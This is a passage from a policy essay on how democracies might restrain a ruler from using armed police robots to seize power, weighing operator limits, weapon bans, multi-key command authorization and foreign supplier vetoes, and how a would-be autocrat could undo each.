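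In the city example, a limit of four robots per operator would mean 5,000 operators instead of 500. The ruler would have to be less selective about operators, and each would have more time to consider a request. A limit of one robot per operator would leave him little reason to buy the robots, since he would need more people than before.

The limit would be easy to remove, though. If the software could support 40 robots per operator, the ruler could suspend the law, send most of the operators home and keep the 100 he trusted most. A legislature could make this less useful by also limiting the number of armed robots. With only 400 robots, he could still suspend the per-operator limit and do without most of his operators, but he wouldn't have a force big enough to hold the city.

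### Bans on armed police robots

Putting fewer weapons on robots would also make a ruler's other tactics less dangerous. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but after lobbying by police, legislators left out a ban on less lethal weapons, so the law allows tear gas and Tasers. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with robots in extreme cases if one of a few senior officers approved. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests.

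A ban on arming robots is harder to undo in secret than a limit on operators, because the government would have to buy, fit and test weapons. But police can improvise, as they did in Dallas when they used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman. Arming thousands of robots would take much longer than putting one explosive on one robot, unless the army already had armed machines it could lend. A ban that covers only the police is therefore weak against a ruler willing to use soldiers at home. It also leaves him free to use unarmed robots to watch people and block streets.

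### Commands that need several keys

The 2016 comment on Duck of Minerva suggested cryptographic methods for regulating commands to automated security forces in democracies, but did not say how they would work. Robots could be built to unlock their weapons only when several people have signed the order with separate digital keys.

Suppose a police chief, a mayor, a judge and two legislators from rival parties each hold a key, and any three can unlock the weapons. A president who already controls the police chief and one of the legislators needs one more. If each of the other three has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will. Requiring four keys would lower his chance of success to about 10 percent, but then any two keyholders who were ill, frightened or stubborn could block a legitimate order.

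American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s. These locks make a weapon much less useful to a thief or a rogue crew, but they also increase the power of whoever holds the codes. Dividing the codes among several people spreads that power only if the ruler can't choose all of them.

He could also change the locks. If software updates don't need the same signatures as orders, one administrator could send every robot a new list of keyholders. If the locks are in hardware, technicians would have to replace them. At two hours per robot, the 600 technicians in the city example could convert all 6,000 in about two and a half working days. That might be long enough for someone to tell a journalist, or for the technicians to stop work.

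A commenter under Bogosian's post worried about a leader who loses an election but still has the codes to a robot army. He wondered whether every citizen could hold a key and vote on what the robots do, but noted that a majority could use them to drive out or kill a minority. He thought the robots might need built-in protections for constitutional rights. But somebody would have to program those protections, and the 2016 comment had already warned that overseeing the programming of very powerful AI systems would be hard.

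### Strained democracies and willing dictators

Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, and it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It argues that some safeguards would still help, because a leader can't remove all of them without help and might never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity.

The case for such rules seems most convincing when a president controls the police but not yet the courts, legislature or cities. Limits on the number of armed robots, separate local commands and independently held keys would then be the best protection, because he would need time or other people's help to undo them. How well records and a duty to refuse work depends more on what his staff expect. An operator has much more reason to fear a court if he thinks the president will lose the next election than if he thinks there won't be one.

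A dictator would have to impose these limits on himself. He might well want two-person approval, rival control rooms and coded locks, because they make it harder for his operators to stage a coup. But he would appoint both approvers, command both control rooms and keep the codes. He would have no such reason to let an independent judge stop his robots.

Foreign suppliers could impose some limits on a ruler. Forethought recommends that contracts between AI companies and governments let each side veto especially dangerous deployments, and a robot maker could likewise keep one of the keys needed to unlock its machines' weapons. That would be a more deliberate check than the one network owners already have by accident, but it would also let a foreign company decide when a country's police may use force. Democracies might refuse to buy on those terms, and a dictator could look for a supplier that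 set fewer conditions.
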